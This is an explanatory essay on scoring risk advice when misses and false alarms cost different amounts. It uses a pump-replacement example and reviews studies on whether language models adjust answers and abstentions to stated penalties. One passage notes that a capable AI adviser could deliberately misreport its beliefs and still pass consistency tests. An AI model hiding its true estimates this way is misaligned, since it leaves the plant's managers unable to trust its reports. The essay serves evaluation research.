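| Advice | No gale | Gale | Storm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go ahead (no warning) | 0 | 1.4 | 2.1 |
| Caution (gale warning) | 0.6 | 0 | 0.7 |
| Avoid (storm warning) | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0 |

The tutorial prints 2.3 in the top right corner, but the formula gives 1.4 + 0.7 = 2.1.

A risk parameter of 0.7 means that the penalty for a miss is 0.7 for every 0.3 for a false alarm, so the threshold probability for a gale is 1 − 0.7 = 0.3, not 0.7. The adviser should give the most severe grade that has more than a 30% chance of being reached or exceeded. In the same notation, the pump has a risk parameter of 0.8.

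Suppose the adviser thinks there is a 65% chance of no gale, a 15% chance of a gale that stays below storm force, and a 20% chance of a storm. "Go ahead" has an expected penalty of 0.15 × 1.4 + 0.20 × 2.1 = 0.63. "Avoid" also has an expected penalty of 0.63, and "caution" has the lowest, at 0.53. The rule gives "caution" too, without the multiplication, because the chance of at least a gale (35%) is above 30% and the chance of a storm (20%) is below it. An adviser who considered only the most likely outcome would have said "go ahead".

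The score is proper because the table is the sum of two two-error scores. One scores the answer to "will the wind reach gale force?" and counts double, and the other scores the answer to "will it reach storm force?". The best answers can't conflict, because both questions use the same threshold and a storm is never more likely than a gale or worse. The weights don't change which advice is best, but they do mean that an adviser with limited time should focus on the gale question.

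The tutorial also simulates a service whose wind forecasts are correct on average. Raising every forecast by 5% lowers the average penalty for forecasts one day ahead from 0.085 to 0.076. The raised forecasts score better because the service had asked for a warning at a 30% chance, and a speed that the wind has a 30% chance of exceeding is higher than the best guess. They produce more false alarms but fewer misses, which are the more serious error. Any adviser who decides what will probably happen and then recommends whatever suits that outcome makes the mistake that the 5% increase corrects.

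Splitting the total penalty into misses and false alarms helps show whether an adviser warns too readily or not readily enough. Taggart and colleagues scored two years of rain forecasts for 110 places in New South Wales, with a warning threshold of 25%. An automated system and the bureau's human forecasters had almost the same average penalty, but misses made up 87% of the automated system's penalty and only 49% of the humans'. The humans overestimated the chance of heavy rain and would have scored 7% better by warning only when their stated probability reached 34%. The automated system underestimated it and would have scored best by warning at 16%.

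### Grading by likelihood

FIRM grades advice by how bad things may get. An adviser can instead grade a single event by how likely it is, for example by calling the risk that the pump fails low, moderate or high. Nicolas Lambert and Yoav Shoham showed in 2009 that payments based on the answer and the outcome can make truthful answers the adviser's best policy if and only if each option covers an interval of probabilities. This is the result as Kahng, Kehne and Procaccia state it in *Strategyproof Mean Estimation from Multiple-Choice Questions* (2020).

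An answer's expected payment changes in a straight line with the adviser's belief that the pump will fail, from what the answer pays if the pump holds to what it pays if the pump fails. No choice of payments can therefore make "clear-cut" the best answer when the risk is below 10% or above 90%, and "toss-up" the best answer in between. If "clear-cut" pays at least as well as "toss-up" at beliefs of 5% and 95%, it must also pay at least as well at 50%, because the difference between two straight lines is itself a straight line. The plant has to split "clear-cut" into "almost certainly fine" and "almost certainly failing" so that each option covers a single interval.

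When the options are intervals, adding up the two-error scores for each cutoff gives a suitable score. With cutoffs of 10% and 40% for the pump, "low" gets a penalty of 0.9 + 0.6 = 1.5 if the pump fails and none if it holds. "Moderate" gets 0.6 if it fails and 0.1 if it holds. "High" gets none if it fails and 0.1 + 0.4 = 0.5 if it holds. An adviser who believes the chance of failure is 30% expects penalties of 0.45, 0.25 and 0.35 for the three answers, and so says "moderate".

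Wording like "it could go either way" can serve as the middle option on these terms, as long as the scorer sets its interval beforehand.

### How bad and how likely

Many warning services use a risk matrix, a grid with severity along one side and likelihood along the other. Taggart and Wilke's risk matrix score applies the two-error score to this grid. For each severity, the forecaster picks a likelihood band, and that choice is scored at every cutoff between bands. The penalty for a false alarm at a cutoff is the cutoff probability, and the penalty for a miss is one minus that probability.

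In their example for Sydney, the severities are more than 100, 150 and 200 millimetres of rain in a day, and the bands are unlikely (under 10%), possible (10% to 40%), likely (40% to 70%) and very likely (over 70%). A forecaster calls 100 millimetres "likely" and both higher amounts "possible", and 136 millimetres fall. The forecaster was right to put 100 millimetres above the 10% and 40% cutoffs but wrong to leave it below 70%, which adds a penalty of 0.3. The forecaster also put both higher amounts above the 10% cutoff, and neither happened, which adds 0.1 for each and brings the total to 0.5. A forecaster who called all three "unlikely" would have put 100 millimetres on the wrong side of every cutoff, for a total penalty of 0.9 + 0.6 + 0.3 = 1.8.

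Each severity level has to mean "at least this bad". Taggart and Wilke show why, using two forecasts on a grid whose categories don't overlap. The first gives a 9% chance each to moderate, severe and extreme rain. No category reaches 10%, so no warning goes out, even though the forecast implies a 27% chance of at least moderate rain. The second gives an 11% chance to moderate rain and none to anything worse, and it triggers a yellow warning. Advice about medicines or investments can go wrong in the same way if the adviser considers each bad outcome separately and finds each too unlikely to mention.

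The matrix also allows different stakes at each level, which the basic FIRM score does not. In the imaginary flood town, a river above 3 metres closes a causeway, one above 4 metres also closes the primary school, and one above 6 metres also cuts off a third of the town. The townspeople judge a miss to be as bad as a false alarm at the lowest level, three times as bad at the middle one and four times as bad at the highest. The thresholds are therefore 50%, 25% and 20%. The townspeople also rate the importance of the three decisions as 1, 3 and 10.

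If the river reaches 5 metres and the forecaster gave no warning, the penalty is 0.5 × 1 + 0.75 × 3 = 2.75. If the forecaster had warned of all three levels, the only error would be a false alarm for the top level, with a penalty of 0.2 × 10 = 2. At 7 metres, the penalty for giving no warning is 10.75. Most of the numbers come from what the townspeople said about their losses, and asking them is the hard part. Taggart and Wilke invented the consultation in this example and call for research on how to run a real one.

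### When nobody knows the stakes

A company that runs a chatbot rarely knows what each user stands to lose, but it can score the advice at every plausible threshold and plot the results. This plot is called a Murphy diagram, after the Allan Murphy who wrote about Finley. It shows the threshold t on the horizontal axis and the average two-error penalty on the vertical axis.

Suppose two advisers each give advice on the same 100 pumps, 30 of which would have failed. The cautious adviser recommends 52 replacements, 24 of them needless, and misses 2 failures. The sparing adviser recommends 22 replacements, 4 of them needless, and misses 12 failures. The cautious adviser's total penalty is 24t + 2(1 − t), and the sparing adviser's is 4t + 12(1 − t).

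| Threshold t | Cautious adviser | Sparing adviser |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 4.2 | 11.2 |
| 0.2 | 6.4 | 10.4 |
| 0.33 | 9.3 | 9.3 |
| 0.4 | 10.8 | 8.8 |
| 0.5 | 13.0 | 8.0 |

At the plant's threshold of 0.2, the cautious adviser has the lower total regret, 320 against 520. If the price of a replacement doubles, the threshold rises to 0.4 and the sparing adviser does better, with 440 against 540. The two advisers' regret lines cross at a threshold of one third because the cautious adviser recommends 30 more replacements and catches 10 more failures, so one in three of its extra replacements catches a failure. The sparing adviser is more accurate, 84% against 74%, so choosing by accuracy would give this plant the worse adviser.

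Loveday, Taggart and Khanarmuei (2023), in *A User-Focused Approach to Evaluating Probabilistic and Categorical Forecasts*, compared real thunderstorm forecasts for the seas north of Australia from human meteorologists and an automated system. Which did better also depended on the threshold, the probability at which a user would act. One habit of the meteorologists shows how this can happen. Over most of the tropics in summer, when the chance of rain was above 34%, they raised the chance of a thunderstorm to at least 30%, which made a storm icon appear on the public forecast. Someone who takes precautions at 25% would then sometimes do so for a storm that the unedited forecast had put at 15%.

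A forecaster that gives probabilities has in effect given separate advice for every threshold, so its Murphy diagram is usually a curve. An adviser that says only "replace it" has given advice for one set of costs, and scoring that advice at other thresholds produces a straight line. The line shows how useful the advice would have been to people with other costs who followed it anyway, not how good the adviser would have been if it had known their costs. For example, the cautious adviser might have recommended far fewer replacements to a plant where each one cost 20.

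When the threshold is uncertain, it is better to narrow it to a range than to average over all thresholds from 0 to 1. For probabilities, an equal average over all thresholds gives half the Brier score, which is why Loveday and colleagues describe the Brier score as weighting all users equally. For bare recommendations, it gives half the share of wrong answers, so it ranks advisers the same way as plain accuracy, which put the ignoramus ahead of Finley. If the plant's managers can agree only that a missed failure is between three and nine times as bad as a needless replacement, the threshold lies between 0.1 and 0.25, and the cautious adviser scores better throughout that range.

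### Asked at one threshold, scored at another

The proof that the two-error score is proper assumes that the adviser's score and the decision maker's choice use the same threshold t. If they differ, the adviser scores better by giving bad advice whenever its belief lies between the two thresholds. Suppose the plant states its costs, which imply a threshold of 0.2, but the vendor trains the adviser on the share of correct answers, which implies 0.5. For any risk between 20% and 50%, the adviser scores best by saying "leave it". This adds 5 to the plant's expected regret at a risk of 30%, and 12.5 at 45%. Nobody would notice the problem from the accuracy figures, because the bad advice raises them.

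Advice can also reflect the adviser's own stakes. *A decision theoretic approach for issuing natural hazard warnings*, by Economou, Stephenson and colleagues, uses separate loss tables for a weather forecaster and a householder because the two lose different things when a warning is wrong. A vendor who expects blame for every failure and none for needless replacements would want its adviser to say "replace it" even at a 5% risk of failure. Scoring the advice at the plant's threshold penalizes that habit, but a score that counted only missed failures would encourage it.

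Under some popular measures, the risk threshold for giving a warning changes while the adviser is working. Taggart and colleagues describe yearly targets for the Australian bureau's fire weather warnings, which should catch at least 70% of events with no more than 40% of warnings being false alarms. An idealised forecaster could reasonably start the year by warning at a risk of about 30%. But a forecaster who has caught plenty of events and raised too many false alarms by late in the year should warn only when an event is nearly certain. A vendor in that position, under a contract with the same targets for pumps, would have a reason in December to leave a pump running at a risk of 60%.

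The critical success index, which divides hits by the total of hits, misses and false alarms, has a similar flaw. Its best threshold is the hits so far divided by the sum of the misses, the false alarms and twice the hits. To maximise the score, a forecaster with Finley's record should therefore warn when the risk reaches 19%, and one with a perfect record when it reaches 50%, though the public's losses are the same in both cases. The extremal dependence score, which the German weather service has used, has a best threshold of zero, so a forecaster maximises it by warning every time.

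The scorer can also exploit a threshold that isn't fixed in advance. Anyone who chooses t after seeing the records of the cautious and the sparing adviser can make either one win. A vendor who sells the sparing one will prefer to report accuracy. The scored record should therefore include the threshold, next to the deadline, with a date showing that it was written down before the outcomes came in.

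As a further safeguard, Taggart and Wilke ask that forecasters receive either the score or a rule for turning probabilities into warnings before they issue any warnings. They also want forecasters to have the weights in advance, so that forecasters know which decisions deserve the most effort.

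## Telling the adviser the stakes, and testing whether it responds

"Replace it" implies a risk above 20% only if the adviser had the plant's costs and took them into account. If an adviser recommends replacing every noisy pump, whatever the price, its advice doesn't reveal its estimate of the risk. The scorer can put the costs in the prompt, but still has to test whether the adviser uses them. Most language models that researchers have tested respond to stated stakes much less than they should.

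Most of these tests use factual questions instead of advice. The model can answer or abstain, and the experimenter changes the penalty for a wrong answer to see whether the model abstains more often.

### Explicit confidence targets

If an exam gives one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a blank, students should guess whenever they are unsure. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that language models guess because most benchmarks grade them this way. The paper proposes stating a confidence target, t, in the question. A correct answer then scores 1, abstaining scores 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t).

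Suppose the model's answer has a probability c of being correct. The expected score for giving it is

c − (1 − c) × t/(1 − t) = (c − t)/(1 − t).

Abstaining scores zero, so the model should answer only when its confidence c is above the target t. The penalty for a wrong answer is 1 at a target of 0.5, 3 at 0.75 and 9 at 0.9. Moon (2026) points out in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* that the 2025 preprint prints a penalty of 2 instead of 3 for the 0.75 target. With a penalty of 2, the break-even confidence is two thirds, so a model that was 70% sure would gain 0.1 on average by answering against the instructions.

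*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) revises the proposal to reward abstention instead of penalizing errors. A correct answer scores 1, abstaining scores t and a wrong answer scores 0. Subtracting t from each score and dividing by 1 − t gives the original scheme, so the incentives are the same, but "abstaining earns 75% credit" is easier to understand than the equivalent penalty of 3 for a wrong answer.

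*Answer or Abstain* (2026) shows that the target is a rescaled version of C. Chow's 1970 rule for when a classifier should decline to answer. When there are only two possible answers, as with whether a pump will fail, a classifier following Chow's rule declines only if t is above one half, because the more likely answer always has at least a 50% chance of being right.

### Why a confidence target is not enough for advice

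Suppose the plant asks "Will this pump fail before the shutdown?" and states a target of 0.5. An adviser who puts the risk at 30% expects a score of 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 for "it won't fail", −0.4 for "it will fail" and 0 for abstaining, so it truthfully answers "it won't fail". If the manager therefore leaves the pump running, the expected regret is 12 instead of 7. This happens even though the adviser made no mistake, because the target, like plain accuracy, penalizes both kinds of error equally.

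| Adviser's estimate of the risk | Best answer at target 0.5 | Best answer at target 0.8 | Better choice for the plant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | It won't fail | It won't fail | Leave it |
| 30% | It won't fail | Abstain | Replace it |
| 60% | It will fail | Abstain | Replace it |
| 90% | It will fail | It will fail | Replace it |

A target of 0.8 would work for this plant if the manager knew how to read the answers. The adviser would say "it won't fail" only when it put the risk below 20%, so the manager could leave the pump in service after that answer and replace it after any other, including "I don't know". But a manager who took "I don't know" as a reason to wait would leave pumps in service with risks of up to 80%. It is simpler to ask for a recommendation and state both costs, as in the two-error score, where the penalties are 0.2 and 0.8.

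Abstaining can also leave the plant worse off. At a target of 0.75, an adviser scores best by abstaining on every pump whose risk it puts between 25% and 75%, and it gets zero for each. It could therefore keep a respectable average by abstaining on all the difficult cases. But if the plant does nothing about those pumps, its expected regret is between 10 and 30 per pump. To prevent this, the scorer can count an abstention as advice to leave the pump running. An adviser could also make its answers safer by weakening them, for instance by predicting that the pump won't fail today, but the deadline in the scored record rules that out.

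Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that the harm from an error depends on the context. A made-up meaning for an acronym does less harm than a made-up capacity limit for an elevator, and overstating that limit is worse than a small mistake in a student's revision notes. A scorer can account for the first difference by raising the paper's target, t, when errors do more harm, but the target can't penalize an overestimate more than an underestimate.

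### Do models follow a stated penalty?

The best models in these experiments responded in the right direction, but not by enough. Kalai and colleagues put 4,326 short factual questions to Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, all of which newer models have since replaced. The models abstained more often as the target rose from 0 to 0.9. But at targets of 0.75 and 0.9, all four scored below zero, so each would have done better by abstaining on every question.

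The same experiment showed that stating the penalty changes which systems score well. The researchers added a safeguard in which a model answers twice and abstains if the two answers disagree. This reduced errors, but it also reduced the number of correct answers, so it lowered scores under ordinary accuracy scoring. With the penalty stated, the safeguard improved every model's score at every target. A developer who chose models by that score would have a reason to adopt the safeguard.

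*Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, January 2026) found that models barely responded to the stakes. It tested ten mostly smaller models, including GPT-5-mini, Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Llama 4 Maverick, on three benchmarks ranging from school-level arithmetic to Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard expert questions. A correct answer earned 1 point, and a wrong one lost up to 100. At the highest penalty, a model should answer only if it is more than 99% sure, but the models still answered almost everything. Telling them to use their confidence to decide whether to answer made almost no difference.

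A model might keep answering because it overestimates its chance of being right, or because it ignores the penalty when it decides. Wang and colleagues also asked the models how confident they were, and the results show both problems. On Humanity's Last Exam, with penalties of 10 or more, answering was justified only if a model's confidence was at least 91%. GPT-5-nano's stated confidence averaged only 51%, but its decisions matched this rule in just 19% of cases. Qwen3-Next's stated confidence averaged 94%, so it would often have answered even if it had followed the rule.

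The researchers then applied the rule themselves, keeping an answer only if the model's stated confidence was high enough for the penalty. This improved the scores of all ten models on Humanity's Last Exam. GPT-5-mini's rose from −0.54 to −0.09, on a scale that adjusts for the size of the penalty. But all ten still scored below zero, the score a model would get for never answering. Applying the threshold this way corrects for a model that ignores the penalty, but not for stated confidence that is far too high.

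Confidence plays some part in what models do. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (March 2026), Kumaran, Daw and colleagues tested GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B, DeepSeek 671B and Qwen 80B on 1,000 questions with four options each. They first made the models answer every question and measured their confidence in each answer. Then they added a fifth option for abstaining and urged the models to avoid errors. GPT-4o abstained on 56.6% of the questions, and its accuracy on the rest was 69.1%, up from 63.7% when it had to answer them all. It was equally likely to answer or abstain when its earlier confidence was about 77%.

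To test whether low confidence caused Gemma to abstain, the researchers changed its internal activations as it processed the questions, pushing them towards or away from the pattern that distinguished its confident answers from its unconfident ones. Gemma abstained on 7.0% of questions under the strongest push towards confidence and on 66.5% under the strongest push away from it.

However, 77% was GPT-4o's own cutoff under a cautious prompt, and advice needs a cutoff that changes with the user's stakes. When Kumaran and colleagues stated a threshold in the prompt, the models abstained more as it rose but did not apply it accurately. Moon notes that GPT-4o abstained on 47% of questions at a threshold of 10%. The best of four options always has at least a 25% chance of being right, so a model that followed the instruction would never have abstained. The prompt described abstaining as asking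 an all-knowing "oracle" for advice, which may have made abstaining too attractive. Wording also mattered for Gemma. Given GPT-4o's prompt, it abstained on fewer than 5% of questions until the threshold reached 80%, and the researchers had to try 20 paraphrases to find a prompt that worked well.

### More abstention is not the same as following the rule

Moon's November 2026 study is the most careful test of whether models respond to the number in the prompt or just to the idea of abstaining. It covers 12 versions of four open models (OLMo 2, OLMo 3, Tulu 3 and SmolLM3), taken from successive stages of their training. The models have 3 to 8 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading commercial models.

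With a target of 0.75, the 12 versions abstained on an average of 20% of questions. Moon then added one line telling them to reply with only an answer or "I abstain", and the average rose to 91%. That rise is weak evidence that the models took the penalty seriously, because they didn't abstain more when the target was higher. Raising it from 0.5 to 0.9 should have raised abstention, but lowered it by 0.8 percentage points with the line and 5.5 points without it.

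A scorer could make the same mistake with pump advice. Suppose an adviser recommends more replacements after the plant adds "a failure costs 50" to its question. The mere mention of a costly failure may have caused the change, and the adviser might have given the same advice if the figure had been 15. The scorer has to vary the number and keep the rest of the sentence the same.

Moon also checked individual questions for contradictions. A model that abstains at a target of 0.5 should not answer the same question at 0.9, unless changing the target changed its belief. Across five targets, between 1% and 40% of questions had at least one such contradiction, depending on the model. This check doesn't require knowing the right answers, so a plant could run it before any of its pumps had failed.

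A model could fail these tests because it has no good estimate of its chance of being right. To rule that out, Moon showed each model its own earlier answer, told it how likely that answer was to be correct (80%, for example), stated the target and asked whether to give the answer or abstain. On a measure where perfect rule-following scores 1 and ignoring the target scores 0, the 12 versions averaged 0.037. Two larger models, Qwen3-14B and Phi-4, scored 0.46 and 0.31. But when those two had to estimate the probability themselves, raising the target from 0.5 to 0.9 increased their abstention by only about 3 points. A model's success at comparing a supplied probability with the target is therefore weak evidence that it will do the same with its own estimate.

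Breaking the task into steps may help. Moon describes earlier work by Cheng-Kuang Wu and colleagues, in which models made better choices when they answered the question, estimated their confidence and worked out the expected value in separate steps. For the pump, that would mean asking the adviser first for the risk, then for the expected cost of each option, and then for a recommendation.

### Training models to follow a target

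If prompting doesn't work, developers can try to train the behaviour, but the first attempts failed. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) found that they failed because a common training method removes the effect of the penalty's size. The model generates several responses to each question, and the method strengthens those that scored above the group's average and weakens those that scored below it. The penalty's size loses its effect because the method also divides each difference from the average by the group's standard deviation.

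Suppose half of the responses to a question are right and half are wrong. At a target of 0.5, right responses score 1 and wrong ones score −1. The average is 0 and the standard deviation is 1, so the method gives them weights of +1 and −1. At a target of 0.9, they score 1 and −9. The average is −4 and the standard deviation is 5, so the weights are again +1 and −1. The target appears in the prompt, but changing it doesn't change the correction the model gets. This happens whenever a group contains only two kinds of result, and most groups in the researchers' training runs contained one or two.

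He et al. stopped dividing by the standard deviation. In the example, the weights then become ±1 at a target of 0.5 and ±5 at 0.9. To stop the highest targets from dominating, they also gradually scaled down the rewards at those targets, which doesn't change when answering is better than abstaining. They trained Qwen3 models with 4 billion and 30 billion parameters on 30,000 questions. As the stated target rose from 0.1 to 0.9, the smaller model's abstention rate across eight benchmarks rose from about 19% to 49%, and its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from about 68% to 81%.

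This is clear evidence that a single model can learn to respond to the number. But 81% is short of the highest target, 90%, and the models did much worse on obscure facts. On SimpleQA Verified, a set of difficult factual questions, even the larger model's accuracy fell short of the stated targets by an average of 37 percentage points, and it scored lower than it would have by always abstaining. The training taught the models to use their confidence, but their confidence was badly wrong on these questions.

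Two other attempts from the same autumn were less successful. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues, 2026) reports no consistent gain from training Qwen3-14B by reinforcement learning in four ways, though the study used only 504 questions. Leaving the model unchanged and training a separate checker to decide which answers to release worked better. On the trivia questions in the main test, the checker released 30.9% of answers, compared with 20.2% for a filter based on the model's own confidence, and the share of released answers that were wrong fell from 23.0% to 14.5%. On a second set of questions, the system still scored lower than it would have by always abstaining.

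Moon trained OLMo 3 on targets of 0.5 and 0.9. At a target of 0.3, which it had not seen in training, the model answered 17% of questions, fewer than the 31% it answered at the stricter target of 0.5. Its caution also depended on the phrasing. At a target of 0.75 it answered 1% of questions, but when Moon added "Keep your reply to a few words", it answered more than 93%. If a plant bought an adviser trained this way, asking for short answers could remove all of the adviser's caution.

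Fixed costs make the problem easier. Moon notes that in work by Mohamadi and colleagues, models each trained for a single penalty did better at high penalties than a confidence threshold applied from outside. A plant whose costs rarely change could train or choose an adviser for those costs, but a general chatbot needs one model to serve users with very different stakes.

### Comparing stated beliefs with recommendations

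When nobody has said how bad each error would be, a scorer can still check whether an adviser's recommendations fit the probabilities it gives. Yamin, Tang and colleagues devised two tests that do this without assuming anything about how bad the adviser considers each error (*When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, 2026). They ask for a probability in one conversation and for a decision about the same case in a fresh one, so that neither reply can influence the other.

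The first test checks whether the adviser's recommendations contain information that its stated probabilities leave out. Suppose an adviser gives each of 100 pumps a 20% risk of failing, which is exactly the plant's threshold for replacement, and recommends replacing 50 of them. If the adviser had no information beyond the 20%, its choice of which pumps to replace was arbitrary, and about 10 pumps in each group should turn out to be failing. If 16 of the pumps it wanted to replace were failing and only 4 of the others, it had information that it didn't include in its probability. Formally, the recommendation should be statistically independent of whether the pump is failing, given the stated probability.

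The second test checks that the adviser's decisions change with its beliefs. As the stated risk rises, the adviser should recommend replacement more often, or at least no less often. With three or more possible actions, the researchers look for a value for each action that represents how much more useful it is when the condition is present than when it is absent. The adviser passes if some set of these values makes the average value of its actions rise with its stated belief.

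Yamin and colleagues prove that an adviser passes both tests if and only if its behaviour could have come from a roughly rational decision maker who held the stated beliefs. Neither test is enough alone. For example, an adviser that gives random probabilities and random advice passes the first test, because its advice contains no information.

The researchers applied the tests to GPT-5 with high and with minimal reasoning, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Scout. Each model was given 200 cases of each of four medical problems (heart disease, diabetes, and fever and crying in children). In each case, it could diagnose the condition, rule it out or defer. All 16 combinations of model and problem failed the first test. To measure how much information the stated probabilities left out, the researchers predicted the true diagnosis from the probability alone and then from the probability and the decision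 together. Adding the decision reduced the prediction error by an average of 5% for GPT-5 with high reasoning and 15% for Llama 4 Scout.

The models did better on the second test. In 9 of the 16 combinations, decisions clearly moved with beliefs, and in 6 more the results were compatible with decisions that either moved with beliefs or did not move. Only Llama 4 Scout's decisions on the fever cases moved the wrong way.

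Rounding could account for some of the failures on the first test. If a model reports "30%" for everything between 25% and 35%, its recommendations will tend to reflect differences that its reported probabilities leave out. The result is still a good reason to score the recommendation even when an adviser also gives a probability, since the recommendation may use more of the adviser's information.

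Passing both tests would not show that an adviser uses the right threshold. An adviser that recommends a new pump only when it puts the risk above 60% is consistent, but it would give a plant whose threshold is 20% the wrong advice whenever it puts the risk between 20% and 60%. Yamin and colleagues also point out that a capable enough adviser could deliberately misreport its beliefs and still pass.

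### Larger stakes bring more caution

Only the ratio of the two regrets should matter to the plant, so costs of $10,000 and $50,000 should lead to the same advice as costs of $10 million and $50 million. Some models don't behave that way. *Benchmarking AI Risk Behaviors* (Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues, 2026) offered models a choice between a sure sum and a gamble with even odds of paying half or one and a half times its average value. The study varied the sure sum to find where each model switched, and repeated this for gambles with average values from $10 to $10 million. A model that chooses only by average value should switch when the sure sum equals the gamble's average. The table shows how much less than the average each model would accept to avoid the gamble.

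| Model | Gamble worth $10 | Gamble worth $10 million |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 10% | 24% |
| Claude Opus 5 | about 5% | about 15% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | about 5% | about 15% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0% | about 8% |

Claude Sonnet 5 would therefore take about $7.6 million for certain over a gamble worth $10 million on average. Two weaker open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama 4 Maverick, stayed within 4% of a gamble's average value, whatever its size.

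Replacing a pump also means paying a fixed cost to avoid a gamble. An adviser that would pay 15% more than the expected loss to avoid the risk would recommend replacement at a risk of about 17%, so a scorer who assumed a threshold of 20% would slightly overestimate its belief. This is only a rough guide, because the gambles in the experiment involved gains at even odds, while the pump involves losses at longer odds.

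Some models were also more cautious when choosing for a person than for themselves. They chose between a sure number of tokens and a gamble worth 10 tokens on average, and nothing depended on the tokens. Kimi K3 switched to the sure amount at 9.6 tokens when choosing for itself and at 7.8 when choosing for a person. Claude Opus 5 switched at 9.1 and 8.0, while GPT-5.6 Sol made no distinction. An adviser's threshold may therefore depend on whether the prompt mentions a worried plant manager or only a pump.

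Caution of this kind can be reasonable. If a loss of $50 million would bankrupt the company, it is more than five times as bad as a loss of $10 million, and the adviser is right to allow for that. The stakes in the record should allow for it too. The plant can avoid the ambiguity by telling the adviser whether the plant's figures already include everything it cares about, and by testing the adviser with costs of the size it faces.

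### A test for the pump adviser

None of these studies gives a model two unequal costs, leaves it to judge the risk, and checks whether its advice changes at the right point. A plant can run this test itself with a few prompts that describe the same pump, keep the cost of a failure at 50, and change only the price of a replacement. Each prompt goes into a new conversation so that the adviser can't make its answers consistent by referring to earlier ones.

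| Price of replacement | 5 | 10 | 15 | 20 | 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold probability | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Adviser A | Replace | Replace | Leave | Leave | Leave |
| Adviser B | Replace | Replace | Replace | Replace | Replace |
| Adviser C | Replace | Leave | Replace | Leave | Leave |

Adviser A's answers fit a belief between 20% and 30%, which is much more than the plant could learn from a single "replace it." Adviser B may think the pump is more likely than not to fail, or it may be ignoring the price. The plant can find out by repeating the questions for a pump in good condition. If B still recommends replacement at every price, the plant can't learn anything about the risk from its recommendations. No single belief fits Adviser C's answers. Its advice may vary from one conversation to the next, so the plant should ask each question several times before drawing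 a conclusion.

If an adviser does badly, the plant can repeat the test and state the risk, as Moon did. Told that the risk is 30%, the adviser should recommend replacement at prices of 5 and 10 and advise against it at 20 and 25. If it now gets these right, it can do the arithmetic and probably has trouble estimating the risk or using its own estimate. If it still gets them wrong, it isn't using the costs at all.

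If an adviser fails the test, its regret still measures what the plant would have lost by following its advice, but the plant can't treat each recommendation as a statement about the risk. The plant can also ask the adviser for a probability and apply the 20% threshold itself, as Wang and colleagues did with their penalties, but this works only if the probabilities are roughly right for the pumps in question. When Moon adjusted models' confidence using one set of trivia questions and then applied a threshold of 0.75 to a different set, the results were worse than if the models had never answered.

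## Letting the adviser choose how much to stake

A bare "replace it" shows only that the adviser puts the risk above 20%. The scorer can find out how far above by letting the adviser choose how much to bet on its recommendation.

Suppose the scorer trades tickets that pay 1 if the pump fails and nothing if it holds. Each ticket costs t, the plant's threshold probability of 0.2, so buying one is worthwhile exactly when replacing the pump is. The adviser buys s tickets, or sells them if s is negative, which is a bet that the pump will hold. Each ticket bought gains y − t, where y is 1 if the pump fails and 0 if it holds, so the gain is either 0.8 or −0.2. The rule for turning these gains into a score determines what the scorer can learn from s.

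### Three payoffs

The simplest score is the profit, s(y − t). An adviser who believes the risk is p expects s(p − t), so each extra ticket adds the same amount. If p is above t, a risk-neutral adviser, who cares only about the average score, wants as many tickets as possible, so the scorer has to set a cap. With a cap of one ticket either way, the adviser buys one ticket whether they believe the risk is 21% or 95%. The scorer learns only which side of the threshold the adviser is on, which was already clear from "replace it". The capped profit is equivalent to the two-error score with its usual penalties of 0.8 and 0.2 doubled, because buying a ticket instead of selling one scores 1.6 more if the pump fails and 0.4 less if it holds.

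To get a graded answer, the scorer has to make each extra ticket cost more than the last. A charge of s²/2 does this:

payoff = s(y − t) − s²/2.

The expected payoff is s(p − t) − s²/2. It changes at a rate of p − t − s as the stake grows, so the adviser should choose s = p − t. With a threshold of 0.2, the best stake is 0.1 at a belief of 30% and 0.75 at a belief of 95%. The scorer can add the stake to the threshold to recover the belief. In effect, the ticket price starts at 0.2 and rises as the adviser buys more, and the adviser stops when the price reaches its own estimate of the probability.

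Staking s in this way is the same as reporting the probability q = t + s under the Brier score. Reporting t would bring a penalty of (y − t)², and reporting q brings (y − t − s)². The improvement is

(y − t)² − (y − t − s)² = 2s(y − t) − s²,

which is exactly twice the payoff. The payoff is therefore strictly proper, like the Brier score. An adviser who believes 30% and stakes 0.1 gains 0.075 if the pump fails and loses 0.025 if it holds, for an average gain of 0.005.

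The third payoff gives the adviser a bankroll and scores it by the logarithm of what is left. This leads to Kelly betting, named after John Kelly, who worked it out in 1956. If the adviser spends a fraction f of its bankroll on tickets, it gets f/t tickets for each unit it owns. Its bankroll is then multiplied by 1 − f + f/t if the pump fails and by 1 − f if it holds. Maximizing

p log(1 − f + f/t) + (1 − p) log(1 − f)

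gives f = (p − t)/(1 − t), which is 0.1/0.8 = 0.125 at a belief of 30%. Beygelzimer, Langford and Pennock (2012), in *Learning Performance of Prediction Markets with Kelly Bettors*, give the same formula, and (t − p)/t for a bet against the event. They also show what happens to the money. Here the bankroll grows to 1.5 times its size if the pump fails, which is 0.3/0.2, and shrinks to 0.875 if it holds, which is 0.7/0.8. Each multiplier is the adviser's probability for what happened divided by the price's, so the logarithm of the bankroll measures how far the adviser beat the price on the logarithmic scoring rule, another strictly proper score.

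| Adviser's belief | Profit only, cap of 1 | With the charge s²/2 | Kelly, share of bankroll |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | sell 1 | sell 0.15 | 75% on holding |
| 21% | buy 1 | buy 0.01 | 1.25% on failing |
| 30% | buy 1 | buy 0.10 | 12.5% on failing |
| 60% | buy 1 | buy 0.40 | 50% on failing |
| 90% | buy 1 | buy 0.70 | 87.5% on failing |

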